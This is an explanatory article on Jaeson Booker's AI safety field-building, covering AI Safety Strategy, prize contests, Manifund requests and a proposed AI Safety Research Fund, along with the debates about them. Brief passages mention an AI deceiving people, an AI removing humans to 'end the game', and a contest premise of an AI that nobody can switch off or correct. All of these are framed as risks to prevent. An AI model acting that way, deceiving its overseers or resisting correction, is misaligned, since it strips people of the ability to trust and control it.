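# Jaeson Booker's field-building projects and organizations for AI safety

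## Booker's start in AI safety and the founding of AI Safety Strategy in 2023

Jaeson Booker is a software engineer and independent researcher in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Since 2023 Booker has tried several times to build organizations and funding channels for the field. The main ones are AI Safety Strategy, a volunteer organization for policy, recruitment and long-term plans that Booker announced in June 2023, and the AI Safety Research Fund, a grantmaking nonprofit that Booker launched in 2025. The latter is separate from the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Such work is usually called field-building, which means enlarging or organizing a research field by recruiting, training, funding or connecting people rather than doing the research. Most of the public record on these projects is Booker's own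 account, and the early part consists largely of plans.

### Training and money for newcomers around 2023

Much of the early money for AI safety came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. Many effective altruists accepted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and an AI catastrophe could cut that future short. Newcomers to AI safety therefore tended to encounter the field on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion board, and on LessWrong, an older forum on reasoning and AI. A lot of writing on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, appeared on one or both.

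Openings appeared on the EA Forum in no particular order. Within 24 hours on 12 and 13 June 2023, it carried a job notice for theoretical researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a call for grant applications of up to $750,000 for AI assurance and safety research, a post on which skills AI governance lacked, and an invitation to a summer mentorship program (EA Forum, 2023). Someone without contacts could take an introductory course, apply to a mentoring program or ask for a small grant to study alone, but had to work out the order without help. *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (Covarrubias, 2023) described a talent pipeline that had grown within a few years from a handful of groups into a large, decentralized community of organizations. *AISafety.com Resources for AI Safety*, which describes a directory of courses and funders, reports that its makers often heard from people who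 had trouble finding the right resources. Linsefors, in *Lots of Links*, tells newcomers that the field's fast growth has left everything "a bit of a mess". These descriptions agree, though people who maintain guides have some reason to emphasize the confusion.

Individual researchers seeking funding often applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), an EA grantmaking fund that long supported such researchers and whose closure became public in 2026. In December 2023, LTFF grantmakers set up the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM), which focuses only on AI risk. Manifund, a more open option, is a website where people post, publicly discuss and fund charitable projects. Some of its money comes through regrantors, who receive a budget from a funder and choose which projects to support.

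Tax law also matters for a project that seeks donations from the public, because donors to a US nonprofit with 501(c)(3) status can deduct their gifts. The nonprofit pays no tax on its charitable income. A project without its own charitable status can look for a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives tax-deductible donations on its behalf.

### Booker's route into the field

Booker came to AI safety from startups and blockchain engineering. In a 2023 application for funding to attend AI Conclave, a month-long residential program on AI, Booker reported founding several technology startups, completing most of an MBA, and auditing blockchain contracts as a senior cybersecurity analyst. Much of the listed work was mechanism design, which means writing rules so that people pursuing their own interests still produce a good collective result. Booker had worked on a decentralized energy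 token, the white paper for a service that feeds outside data to the Algorand blockchain, and a decentralized voting scheme for companies.

According to the same CV, Booker completed both the technical and the governance course of AI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory program, in 2021. During a stay at the Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research (CEEALAR), a residence for people who study or work on EA causes, Booker built a simulation meant to find ways for governments to cooperate on AI safety. A grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism and Effective Ventures paid for further self-study of alignment. Booker also attended an online program that the alignment researcher John Wentworth ran within SERI MATS, a scheme that pairs new researchers with mentors. The program took place in the fall, but the application does not include the year.

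Booker posts on both forums under the name Prometheus, and the application links to a Prometheus post, "Using Consensus Mechanisms as an Approach to Alignment", as a sample of Booker's work. In a LessWrong comment, Prometheus reported having had a poor experience as an applicant to EA Funds, which housed the LTFF, and had the impression that one full-time person was managing three funds.

The consensus-mechanisms post, published on the EA Forum on 11 June 2023, combined Booker's blockchain and alignment work. Booker split alignment into two problems: getting AI to do what humans want, and getting humans to agree on what that is. The proposed design borrowed from futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's scheme in which people vote on values and bet on beliefs. People around the world would set limited goals with end dates, such as cutting malaria by some percentage. Others would bet on which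 policies would reach each goal and on whether people would still approve of a policy after its adoption. The approval votes would start minutes apart, spread out to a year, ten years and then a hundred years, and continue indefinitely. Booker hoped that an AI trained continuously on these predictions would never reach a point where it could safely deceive people.

Booker acknowledged that the game theory and design still had to be worked out, after which a test network with play money might follow. Booker's biggest worry was that the AI would learn some proxy for human approval and pursue that instead. Booker called the approach "kind of awful" and said the same of most of its rivals. According to Booker, the proposal won a prize from Superlinear, a platform for EA prize contests. It received 14 points (the site's tally of readers' votes) and no comments on the EA Forum.

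### What AI Safety Strategy was for

Three days later, on 14 June 2023, Booker announced "AI Safety Strategy—A new organization for better timelines". Booker used "strategy" to mean a mixture of governance, onboarding new people, and plans for alignment, with one team looking at how they fit together. Booker argued for a new organization on the grounds that very few groups did this and almost nobody worked on it full time.

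The claim that almost nobody was doing strategy was an overstatement if taken literally. The research organization Rethink Priorities had an AI Governance & Strategy team, which published an overview of its work the following week. But Rethink Priorities' *Project proposal* suggested that someone start a scenario analysis group for AI safety strategy, so people there evidently saw room for more. The claim that few people were combining governance, recruitment and technical plans is easier to defend.

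Booker had also changed position on public policy. In a comment written as a conversation between an older and a newer self, Booker, posting as Prometheus, recalled thinking in 2022 that the field should avoid public campaigning if possible, because alarm among people who only half understood the issue might lead to bad laws or make AI a partisan issue. By 2023 the public was growing alarmed anyway, and Booker compared the situation to a forced move in chess. Booker had been talking to young people who were frustrated that they had no way to help with AI risk, and feared that people outside the EA and LessWrong circle would feel excluded and act on their own.

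The organization's stated goal was a stable equilibrium in which humanity survives and flourishes as machine intelligence keeps rising, and nobody gains much by departing from it. Booker set four aims under this goal.

The first aim was to lengthen timelines by delaying the arrival of dangerously powerful AI, so that safer designs were more likely to come first. Booker thought a single pivotal law might do this, or many small policies that each added a little time. For this, Booker wanted people who could draft sound policy and people who could get it adopted. The plan included no particular bill, target legislature or estimate of how much delay any measure would cause.

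To accelerate alignment, Booker proposed a pipeline between groups that did not talk to each other enough:

1. New recruits would learn from AI Safety Strategy which onboarding organizations could train them.
2. Alignment research organizations would tell the trainers what skills they were looking for.
3. The research organizations would then know where to go when they wanted to hire.
4. People who would sooner found a research group than join one might get help from an outside body such as Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities.

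AI Safety Strategy would make introductions rather than train or employ these people itself. Booker reported already working closely with some onboarding organizations and sending them people Booker had personally advised. Booker intended to connect the trainers to research organizations but had not yet done so. Introductions would have helped a great deal if the main obstacle to faster research was that recruits and employers could not find each other. If research groups instead lacked the money to hire, a better pipeline would mostly have sent them better-prepared applicants for the same few jobs. Booker wanted several part-time helpers or advisers for the project, ideally from each part of the pipeline.

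The third aim was coordination between governments, between AI companies, and between the factions within a government that must agree to pass a law. Booker expected these kinds of coordination to overlap. For example, companies and governments might jointly create agencies to monitor AI, or safety researchers might advise legislators on risk assessment and rules for independent audits. Booker called these tall orders, and thought they might need a few part-time helpers and perhaps one full-time employee with a strong background in international relations.

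Booker's last topic was what humanity should do in the long term if it found a safe path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. An early answer could lower the risk of violence between parties competing to reach AGI first. It could also help in the present, because a party that expects to do tolerably well under a shared plan has less reason to race or break a safety agreement. The work called for someone with deep experience in game theory or ethics, possibly with a board of advisers.

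The organization had a wide remit, but all its workers were volunteers, "pending funding", and Booker gave no budget and named no prospective donor. Relying on volunteers also fit poorly with Booker's views on hiring. In another forum comment, Prometheus argued that alignment organizations should outbid companies like Meta on salaries and perks, since nobody could expect all talented people to work on safety out of altruism.

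### "Slaying the Hydra" and the case for strategy

Booker argued more fully for thinking about the whole race in "Slaying the Hydra", an essay dated 23 June on the EA Forum (2023), nine days after the announcement. Even if someone persuaded DeepMind to halt a dangerous project, OpenAI and Meta's AI lab would still be racing, so the danger would return, as a hydra grows new heads. Meanwhile every player would gain more possible moves until somebody made one that ended the game, and Booker thought the simplest such move was to remove humans from the board. The proposed remedy was a new "game board", with rules built into the technology, that would reward cooperation enough for the old players to join. A commenter found this vague and confusing, and asked whether the board was geopolitics, company policy, a crypto protocol or something else, and why governments and companies would hand over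 power to it. Prometheus answered that it was none of those things and did not need their agreement, because existing institutions would be too slow to matter much once AI took off. People would join a decentralized computing network because it benefited them, much as they use social media without anyone writing its recommendations into a constitution. This explains why people might join, but it leaves the network's rules almost as undefined as before, and Booker conceded that a decentralized network without safeguards would probably be worse than anything a major AI company could create.

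The essay closely fits the organization's search for a stable equilibrium. It counts against a program of new laws and cooperation between governments, because Booker wrote there that political institutions cannot adapt at the speed of AI and that international treaties are harder still. The two positions are compatible if policy only has to buy time while somebody builds the new system, and the announcement presented longer timelines as a way to make safer AI more likely. Booker did not say how much time the new system would need.

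### Reception and later traces

The announcement drew little attention, receiving 8 points and no comments, and the figures were the same in a later copy of the EA Forum (2023) listing. Another post from the same day, on why EA organizations should be open about their scope, had 191 points and 21 comments when the listing was first copied. Points measure attention more than merit, but the group needed attention because it was recruiting volunteers through the post.

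Booker listed a Discord chat group, a projects board and a "first policy report" as current progress. Only the report would have been a finished product, but a search found no copy, and its subject and authors remain unclear. A search also found no grants to AI Safety Strategy, no membership figures and no notice that the group had closed.

The day after the announcement, Booker launched a small prize contest, AI Safety Strategy's *Aligned Objectives Prize Competition*, to be judged by Booker and unnamed others at the organization. In the AI Conclave application, Booker still claimed to manage the Discord group but doubted being able to do much to "synthesize a strategy org" without meeting collaborators in person, which suggests that the organization was then still mostly a plan. An older copy of Booker's Manifund profile has the tagline "AI Safety Strategy - Founder". By November 2026,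 the live profile read "Previous software engineer, AI researcher, and startup founder" and did not mention the group.

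## Prizes, matchmaking and a request for travel funding in 2023

Alongside AI Safety Strategy, Booker tried several smaller efforts: a $500 prize contest, a $500 gift to someone else's contest, a sign-up sheet for people who wanted to start research groups, and requests for money on Manifund. Only the gift has a well-documented result.

### The Aligned Objectives Prize

Booker's own contest addressed the last of AI Safety Strategy's aims, a long-term plan for humanity. Entrants had to assume that researchers had solved the technical part of alignment, and design what the AI should do. The prize pool started at $500, and others could add to it. The deadline was 1 August 2023, just under seven weeks after the launch, and Booker might extend it if few entries came in or none looked promising.

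The rules relaxed two real-world difficulties. First, the AI would safely pursue whatever goal the entrant chose, so an AI with the sole goal of eliminating cancer would actually cure it and would not kill all humans to stop new cases. Second, entrants had some political or other influence, enough to push an idea a long way but not enough to impose one that people hated or ignored. The goal then had to fit five constraints:

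- Major political actors, such as NATO and China, would not oppose it.
- AI companies would have an economic interest in implementing it.
- It would not provoke a massive public backlash.
- Nobody could turn the AI off, or change its basic architecture or its goal, once it was running.
- No later intelligence would ever surpass the AI, which would run until the stars faded.

Booker and others at AI Safety Strategy would favor simple and original ideas over complex or familiar ones, and mark down weird ones. They would rank an idea that pleased few parties but had almost no opponents above a more popular idea that some parties would fight. Acceptance in wealthy industrialized countries would count for more than acceptance elsewhere, which Booker called unfortunate but realistic, given where companies were likely to develop AI. For the most subjective criterion, the long-term future, Booker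 would imagine many minds with different values and prefer outcomes that more of them would find at least moderately okay.

Booker singled out extrapolated volition as an idea that would lose a lot of points for complexity. This is the proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Booker's reason was that nobody knows how robust a future alignment method will be, and it may be far easier to align an AI to a simple objective than to a complex one. That worry is sensible for real AI but odd in a contest whose first rule was that the AI would safely pursue any goal. The ban on later changes makes it odder, because a simple goal that nobody can revise preserves its designer's mistakes forever, while extrapolated volition at least leaves room for people to have been wrong about what they want. Such ideas might have regained some points under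 the "many minds" criterion, but Booker did not say how much weight each criterion had.

There is no public sign of an entry, a winner or an extension, and the announcement had no comments as of October 2026. Entrants could send their work to Booker or submit it through a bounty website, so there may have been entries that don't appear on the forum. It is unclear whether Booker paid the $500.

### The gift to the Critique-a-Thon

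On the day Booker's contest was due to close, AI-Plans.com began the Critique-a-Thon, a ten-day event. The website, founded by Kabir Kumar, collects alignment plans and criticisms of them, and already had more than 100 plans. In Manifund's *AI-Plans.com Critique-a-Thon $500 Prize Fund Proposal*, Kumar asked for $500 for three main prizes of $200, $125 and $75 and two honorable mentions of $50 each. The grant would be the site's first outside funding.

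Booker deposited $500 on Manifund and gave all of it to the event, and Kumar later withdrew the money. In *AI-Plans.com*, a later Manifund request for $10,000, Kumar's team credited the gift to AI Safety Strategy, although it went through Booker's personal account. The gift is the only publicly recorded payment in the organization's name.

Participants spent the first two days listing ways alignment plans can go wrong. They then chose a few plans and labeled each with up to five of these vulnerabilities, citing evidence from the plan and giving their confidence as a percentage. For the next four days they argued in pairs, one defending the labels and the other questioning them, and swapped sides and partners along the way. They spent the last two days finding faults in each other's reasoning. The announcement, *AI-Plans.com 10-day Critique-a-Thon*, listed accuracy, precision, communication,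 evidence and novelty as the judging criteria. A critique that misrepresented a plan would count as unfair.

In *Looking for judges for critiques of Alignment Plans*, Kumar reported that participants had submitted and refined more than 40 critiques, with 11 in the final set. Peter Park, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, and a few others had helped with judging, but it was still the bottleneck, and Kumar asked for more volunteers. The event also produced a general list of vulnerabilities, which Kumar said several people had found useful.

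The event would probably have taken place without Booker's money. Kumar had at least 13 people signed up before anyone had funded a prize, and later had 20. When a commenter on Manifund suggested a larger prize fund, Kumar preferred a small target because it was more likely to produce any prize at all. The prizes may still have made people work harder, and $500 for more than 40 critiques comes to about $12 each. The second event had a $1,000 prize fund and drew over 70 submissions. According to a 2024 Manifund request, also titled *AI-Plans.com*, a private donor had by then given about $5,000, of which $2,000 went to prizes for the second and third events. Booker backed the contest before this larger funding arrived, but there is no evidence that the gift helped to attract it.

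### A sign-up sheet for founders

Booker's attempt to bring founders together needed no money and began as a comment on Hobbhahn (2023), *There should be more AI safety orgs*. Hobbhahn, who had recently started the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argued that existing organizations were growing too slowly to absorb the people who wanted to work on safety. Hobbhahn guessed that the field had 2 to 20 times as much usable talent as places for it, depending on how much training one was willing to provide, but admitted having no solid method for the estimate. Hobbhahn described many people as "lurking", meaning that they would not start an organization themselves but would quickly join one if somebody else did. The main bottleneck seemed to be bringing them together.

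Booker responded by creating an open Google Doc where anyone interested in joining or creating an organization could add their name, contact details, research interests and current skills. Booker hoped a network would grow in which people with matching interests would first do research together, then build organizations and find funding. Booker posted the same comment on LessWrong and the EA Forum.

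The document fits Hobbhahn's diagnosis well, up to a point. Hobbhahn also thought it might be enough for one person to commit and take charge, but a list of names does not supply that person, and Booker did not describe anyone whose job would be to go through the list and introduce people. A commenter on the same post wanted new groups to sit under established ones, out of concern that more independent organizations would mean more leaks of dangerous information and more accidental work on AI capabilities. A list open to everyone does not protect against either risk.

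Strangers who met through Booker's list would then have had a hard time getting money from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, or from the LTFF. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy commented that its teams were badly understaffed and that only one person there, Cotra, focused primarily on technical research grants. Open Philanthropy also set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person's training. A manager at the LTFF guessed that, even with twice the donations, the fund would probably put independent researchers and existing grantees ahead of most new organizations.

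Neither copy of Booker's comment received a reply, and no organization is known to have started because of the document. Public matchmaking did work for at least one person in the same discussion, a machine learning engineer who was tired of a year and a half of solitary research. They described their experience, asked for collaborators or a job, and later added that the post had connected them with a good position in an existing team. The engineer's detailed personal appeal gave readers much more information than a row in a list would.

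### Requests for money on Manifund

AI Conclave had accepted Booker for its full four-week fellowship, and Booker asked Manifund donors to cover room and board. The full program cost $7,000, two weeks cost $4,000, and one week cost $2,500, which was five times as much as either prize fund.

Booker wanted to discuss ideas, brainstorm about risks and solutions, learn more about the field, and perhaps find collaborators for future projects. Booker had no other funding and needed the money quickly. When asked for the most likely causes of failure, Booker gave only one, "Not getting funding in time." Booker did not mention a more interesting risk, that of attending for a month and leaving with no collaborators and no plan.

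Chris Leong, a commenter on Manifund, suggested that Booker give more personal background and explain how attending would benefit AI safety. Booker replied that a strategy organization needed this level of in-person contact. The application contains the same words and Booker's CV, so Booker may have expanded it after Leong's comment. In the reply, Booker made a fair case for meeting collaborators in person but did not explain why AI Conclave was the right place or whom Booker hoped to meet there.

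The request raised nothing on Manifund. As of November 2026, Booker's transaction history there showed two deposits and two donations to other people's projects, $600 in all, and no incoming grants. Booker may have attended with money from elsewhere, but there is no public account of it.

An older version of Booker's profile lists two more requests, "Research and engineering multi-agent alignment" and "Jaeson's Independent Alignment Research and work on Accelerating Alignment", which also raised nothing. Both titles suggest that the money was mainly for Booker's own research. The second request could have included some field-building, since Booker had also applied the idea of accelerating alignment to AI Safety Strategy's recruitment pipeline, but "accelerating alignment" can equally mean building tools for researchers.

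### Pay, status and measurable results

Booker's projects ran on very little, but Booker wanted the field to spend heavily on talent. Posting as Prometheus, Booker argued for this in comments on a 2023 EA Forum post against lavish perks at altruistic organizations. The post's author, whose own company had stopped paying for business-class upgrades, thought such perks flatter staff and weaken a culture built around a mission. Booker thought AI safety was different, and would want to offer alignment researchers first class if Meta's AI staff could fly business class. Booker argued that perks and luxurious retreats mark a job as high status, which attracts talented people.

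San Francisco was full of people working 70 hours a week or more to get ahead in AI. Booker hoped to turn that ambition toward alignment by rewarding results that people could check, rather than paying for prestige alone. Booker's examples were a provable solution to some part of the problem and a huge discovery in interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside. If someone produced results like these, Booker did not much care why they had done the work.

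Other commenters doubted this. One asked whether the field should want people who came mainly for the money, and whether it could sustain a bidding war with a company like DeepMind. Booker conceded that nobody could outbid OpenAI, because people would choose its prestige over higher pay, but said not everyone could get a job there. Booker thought clear measures of success would solve the problem of value drift, where an organization or its staff gradually lose sight of the original mission. Booker admitted that such measures were harder to set outside interpretability, but said other areas also had subproblems with checkable solutions.

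Another commenter asked whether one money-minded researcher paid $200,000 would achieve more than two committed ones paid $100,000 each. Booker found the division into greedy and non-greedy people strange, and argued that ambitious people competing to get there first push one another to work faster. Booker also expected much more funding to reach AI safety as public interest grew. That would make high salaries easier to afford, but not necessarily the best use of the money.

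The same commenter feared that highly paid staff would drift into capabilities work, either with their employer or by leaving for a better offer. A third commenter pointed out that a large payroll can push an organization's leaders toward whatever brings in revenue. Booker replied that everyone was already pushing hard on capabilities and that safety work could hardly avoid the risk. However, Booker would not fund someone interested only in status to start an organization. Respected senior figures could also act as gatekeepers and call out poor work. Gatekeeping is a reasonable check on bad research, but it does little about the payroll problem, because that pressure falls on the leaders themselves. Researchers who make measurable gains in interpretability can also still take their skills to a capabilities team.

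Hobbhahn's account of the job market also counts against Booker's argument. If there were already several good applicants for every place, higher pay would mostly have attracted more applicants. Booker's case is stronger for the few researchers whom the largest companies were competing to hire. But Hobbhahn thought that many worried employees of technology companies would move to safety organizations if there were places for them, and that the risk of going independent held them back, so they needed stable jobs more than first-class travel.

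## The 2025 proposal for an AI Safety Research Fund and the objections to it

Booker turned to grantmaking in mid-2025 with a Manifund proposal, *The AI Safety Research Fund*, for a fund financed by public donations. The fund had a longer prospectus by that autumn. Unlike AI Safety Strategy, the plan drew replies from several people who fund or train safety researchers, and most of them doubted that the field needed another fund.

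### Booker's case for a new fund

Booker thought AI safety depended on too few donors. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, mainly distributes money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) relied mostly on the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. When a large donor changes priorities or fails, many grantees lose funding at once. Booker's examples were the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, which depended on a cryptocurrency fortune, and Good Ventures' withdrawal from certain areas. Booker also suspected that researchers were changing their ideas to match what a few donors believed.

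This part of the case is well supported. Todd estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving acknowledged this itself in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) and hoped that other donors would correct its blind spots. The 2025 figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $566 million, of which $409 million (72%) came from Coefficient, though the total counts some money twice.

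Booker also complained that funders' decisions were slow and opaque. According to the prospectus, some unnamed funders promised decisions within four weeks but took more than five months on average. Booker had heard of people who gave up on safety and went to work on AI capabilities. The prospectus adds that major funds had no full-time staff dedicated to AI safety. That was wrong for at least one funder Booker discussed, since the donor adviser Longview had six AI grantmakers going into 2026.

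Booker also wanted to fund new or "weird" projects that established funders passed over. Todd partly agreed, saying that Open Philanthropy could easily miss grants to individuals, urgent requests and new organizations that needed less than $250,000. As a rough indication of demand, a 2026 program called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for $1 million in grants. Manifund reports that reviewers endorsed 91 of them and that the money covered 33.

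Booker's claim that longtermism deters donors has the least evidence. Booker argued that someone worried about AI but indifferent to the far future had no obvious place to give. The LTFF and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund both took donations online, but Booker thought their longtermism put people off, and both also supported work on other dangers such as pandemics. Booker's example of such a donor, a software engineer earning $100,000 to $300,000 a year, is plausible, but Booker cited no poll of such people and no donor who had turned away for this reason. The prospectus also raises a separate concern about trust, that most existing funders have close ties to the big AI companies.

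### The survey and the funding ratio

For evidence that money was short, Booker turned to a survey from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate areas of technical safety and security work, and 53 did so. The full list had 105 areas, and people rated only those they knew. They scored each area from 1 to 5 on two statements:

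- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- **Tractability:** another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average ratings for importance and tractability and published the 15 most promising areas. They said an area needed at least three ratings and an average of at least 4 on both measures, but two of the 15 have tractability averages of 3.86 and 3.5. The top area, forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow, was ranked on three ratings of importance and four of tractability. O'Brien and colleagues advise treating the results as one piece of evidence among many.

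In their introduction, O'Brien and colleagues listed a lack of resources, a lack of expertise and uncertainty about priorities as bottlenecks, to explain why they were doing a survey. On Manifund, Booker misread this list as something the survey had "found". The survey responses contain weaker evidence about funding. Of the 31 people who favored work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main obstacle.

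In the prospectus, Booker described the 15 areas more accurately but called several of them "critical funding gaps". An expert can believe that $10 million would help an area without believing that nobody else will provide it. O'Brien and colleagues did conclude that evaluations of dangerous capabilities get too little money. But $10 million for one area is 100 times what Booker first hoped to raise, and Booker's funding list left out the evaluations of biological and cyber risks that ranked near the top. The list leaned toward new kinds of interpretability, "moonshot" ideas and systems of many interacting AIs, and only the last of these clearly matched the experts' favorites.

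The prospectus also compares a projected $360 billion for AI capabilities in 2025 with $110–130 million a year for safety, "a funding ratio of 2,800-to-1". Booker evidently used the upper safety figure, which gives about 2,770 to 1. The lower figure gives about 3,300 to 1.

The safety figure was probably too low. It is close to the $111.2 million that a contributor to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counted for 2024. However, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts that funder's commitments alone at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, covering technical safety, security and field-building. The 2025 total would by itself cut the ratio to about 1,000 to 1, though Booker could not have known it because it came out a year later. Coefficient had also estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9–15 billion, was about 20 times as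 large as AI safety philanthropy, which implies $450–750 million for safety in 2024.

These ratios are all lopsided, but they don't show how much safety research should cost, because companies spend much of their AI money on chips and buildings, while a small grant for safety research mostly pays someone's salary.

### How the fund would work

Booker planned to separate raising money from giving it away, so that each got full attention. One cycle would have four periods:

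1. The fund would raise money.
2. Booker and the advisers would set priorities to suit the amount raised.
3. The fund would open a grant round and look for strong applicants, perhaps rewarding people who found them.
4. The fund would decide on the applications.

Applicants would begin with a short form, which would let the fund quickly turn down people it was unlikely to support. The rest would fill in a longer form. Once the fund had grown, applicants for small grants would fill in a simpler version of the longer form. The prospectus puts the limit for small grants at $20,000 in one place and suggests $10,000 in another.

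The fund would answer every applicant by a stated date, which Booker intended to set using pessimistic forecasts. Booker also promised regular updates "if delays occur", which weakens the guarantee a little. Fixed dates would spare applicants the uncertainty Booker complained about, but they would not necessarily make the process fast, since someone who had an idea just after a round closed would have to wait for the next one. When EA Funds replaced the LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund in 2026, it instead aimed to keep applications always open, because opportunities rarely arrive on schedule.

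Donors could give anything from $10 a month to a major gift. A fiscal sponsor would make the donations tax-deductible from the start. The charity Anti Entropy first agreed to be the sponsor on the condition that Booker raise some money, but the fund later used a different sponsor. After working with the advisers for 12 to 24 months, Booker hoped to leave the sponsor and set up an independent charity with the advisers as trustees. As the fund grew, separate managers would take charge of different research fields.

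Booker did not cap the share of donations that could go to running costs or create a separate budget for salaries, reasoning that staff shortages had held back other funds. That is a sensible lesson to draw from the LTFF, but the arrangement would require a lot of trust from a $10 donor, who would not know in advance how much of the gift would reach a researcher.

The fund needed $25,000 in pledges to start. Its full target was $100,000, from anchor donors giving $10,000–25,000, founding supporters giving $1,000–5,000, and smaller regular donors. The money would pay the sponsor's fee, the setup costs and the first grants. The first grant round was due in September 2025.

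These are small sums for a grantmaker. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* estimates that $1 million pays for about ten person-years of research and career changes, so $100,000 would have paid for about one, before costs. But EA Funds argues that a first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens.

### A portfolio instead of cost-effectiveness estimates

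Many EA funders try to estimate how much good a grant will do per dollar. Booker refused to do this, arguing that the math is often meaningless and mostly justifies intuitions people already had. The fund would behave more like an angel investor, who backs many young companies in the hope that one or two succeed enormously. Booker would look for "unicorns" in alignment research that others had missed, stay in touch with grantees, and help them find collaborators or further funding.

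Booker would then give little weight to any single failed grant and judge the portfolio as a whole by how much research it produced, how many other researchers built on that work, and what new understanding resulted.

A good argument for this approach is that early research is hard to predict, and a precise estimate of its value can mislead. EA Funds also expects most early-stage grants to return little and a few to return enough to justify the rest. But Booker's measures lack a common unit, such as the price an investor eventually sees a company sell for, and have no level that would count as failure. Almost any set of grants produces some research and insight, so without even a rough estimate of what the same money would have done elsewhere, a donor can't tell whether the portfolio did more good than a gift to an existing group.

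### The discussion on Manifund

Marcus Abramovitch, who chooses grants as a Manifund regrantor, asked for an example of a funding gap left by Open Philanthropy, SFF, the LTFF, Manifund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF). Abramovitch also asked what urgent work was unfunded, and which donors Booker was working with who did not currently give to AI safety but would.

Booker answered with the survey and three cases. AI Safety Camp, a research program for newcomers, had almost shut down for lack of money. Lighthaven, an event venue in Berkeley, had struggled for years. The LTFF had turned down Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research sprints, because the LTFF was short of money. Open Philanthropy had not replied to Apart in the expected time. These cases support the complaint about unreliable funding, but they are poor examples of overlooked early-stage work because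 all three organizations were well known.

Booker admitted to knowing little about AISTOF, which was a weakness in his proposal because both funds aimed to fill gaps. JueYan Zhang founded AISTOF in 2023 to fill urgent ones, and it gave about $15 million in 2025. However, it has no open application and no formal way to donate, so it would not have met Booker's other aims.

Booker thought the field did too much "whale hunting" for donors and wanted to approach "sub-billionaires" with few ties to AI safety, as well as the general public, but named no prospective donors. The later prospectus mentions interest from "many prominent VCs" (venture capitalists) but doesn't name them either.

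Anton Makiievskyi asked why Booker did not become a Manifund regrantor, since the system was already set up and Manifund wanted more regrantors. Chris Leong added that regranting could test whether Booker suited the work and build credibility. Booker was open to it but thought Manifund could not grow in the way the fund needed to and was not approaching the same donors. Booker also worried about choosing grants to look good to other regrantors. That is a real risk, but a fund that depends on public donations also has to look good to its donors.

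Regranting would have tested Booker's judgment of people and projects at almost no cost, though it would not have tested the fundraising plan. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, asked about that judgment. He wanted to know why donors should give to Booker rather than directly to safety organizations or to the LTFF, and whether Booker had a record of good grants or a plan to exploit something other funders were neglecting.

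Booker replied that supporters should think of the fund as a bet on raising ten times as much money, from people outside EA, rather than as a bet on better decisions. This changed the proposal, because the search for unicorns only makes sense if Booker and the advisers can see value that other grantmakers miss. If they can't, the only reason for the fund is to bring in new donors, and somebody else could choose the grants.

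Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS training program, pressed this point hardest. Kidd first asked about ARM, which had the same grantmakers as the LTFF but did not focus only on longtermism. Booker thought ARM was still being set up and feared it would be as short of capacity as the LTFF. Kidd shared that fear but asked why Booker wanted to start a separate fund instead of helping a proven team, and why a lack of money and competent grantmakers would not hold back the new fund too. Kidd argued that if Booker had found good grantmakers, they could join ARM or use Manifund. Kidd suggested Booker might reply that ARM's standards might be too high for them and that Manifund might not attract donors.

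Kidd advised Booker to ask ARM what it lacked. Booker could help it hire if it needed grantmakers, or, if it needed money, build something like The Life You Can Save, an organization that encourages people to pledge donations to charities it recommends. Kidd thought Booker should try regranting, and then perhaps start a fund, only if ARM could not or would not accept help. Kidd did not want Booker to drop the project, and saw a greater need for an organization that promoted giving than for another, less experienced grantmaker.

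Booker had already contacted ARM. Its team had encouraged the creation of separate funds and told Booker to ask again about working together in a few months, once it had settled its strategy. This fairly answers the objection that Booker was going around ARM. Booker never responded to the suggestion to create an organization that promotes giving, or explained how the new fund would avoid the shortage of grantmakers.

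That shortage was real at the top of the field. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 appeal for job applicants, Coefficient Giving said it expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and that millions usually went unspent when it was short a grantmaker. Booker's fund had several advisers but very little money. If the advisers were good at choosing grants, they might have done more good at a funder that already had money.

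### The tenfold estimate

Booker called the tenfold figure a "guestimation". It could mean that each dollar given at the start would later bring in ten, so $100,000 would lead to $1 million, which is also the yearly income the prospectus aims for in its third phase. Or it could mean that all giving to AI safety could grow tenfold, to $1.1–1.3 billion a year on the prospectus's figures. The second meaning seems to be the intended one, because Booker went on to suggest that the potential could reach 100 or even 1,000 times, with billions flowing into the field in 2027.

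Either way, the estimate depends on three assumptions: that many people outside EA are worried about AI, that a good number of them would give money, and that they don't give now because they lack an easy way to do it. Booker offered no data for the last two.

Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that its public fund raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, or about $690 each. Booker's fund would need about 1,450 donors giving that average to raise $1 million a year, or about 8,300 people giving $10 a month. That is hard for an unknown fund but not absurd. Raising $1 billion would take about 1.4 million donors giving the Longview average. Longview posted its appeal on the EA Forum, so the results don't show how much a campaign aimed at other people could raise. But Longview already had professional grantmakers and a track record, which Booker's fund did not.

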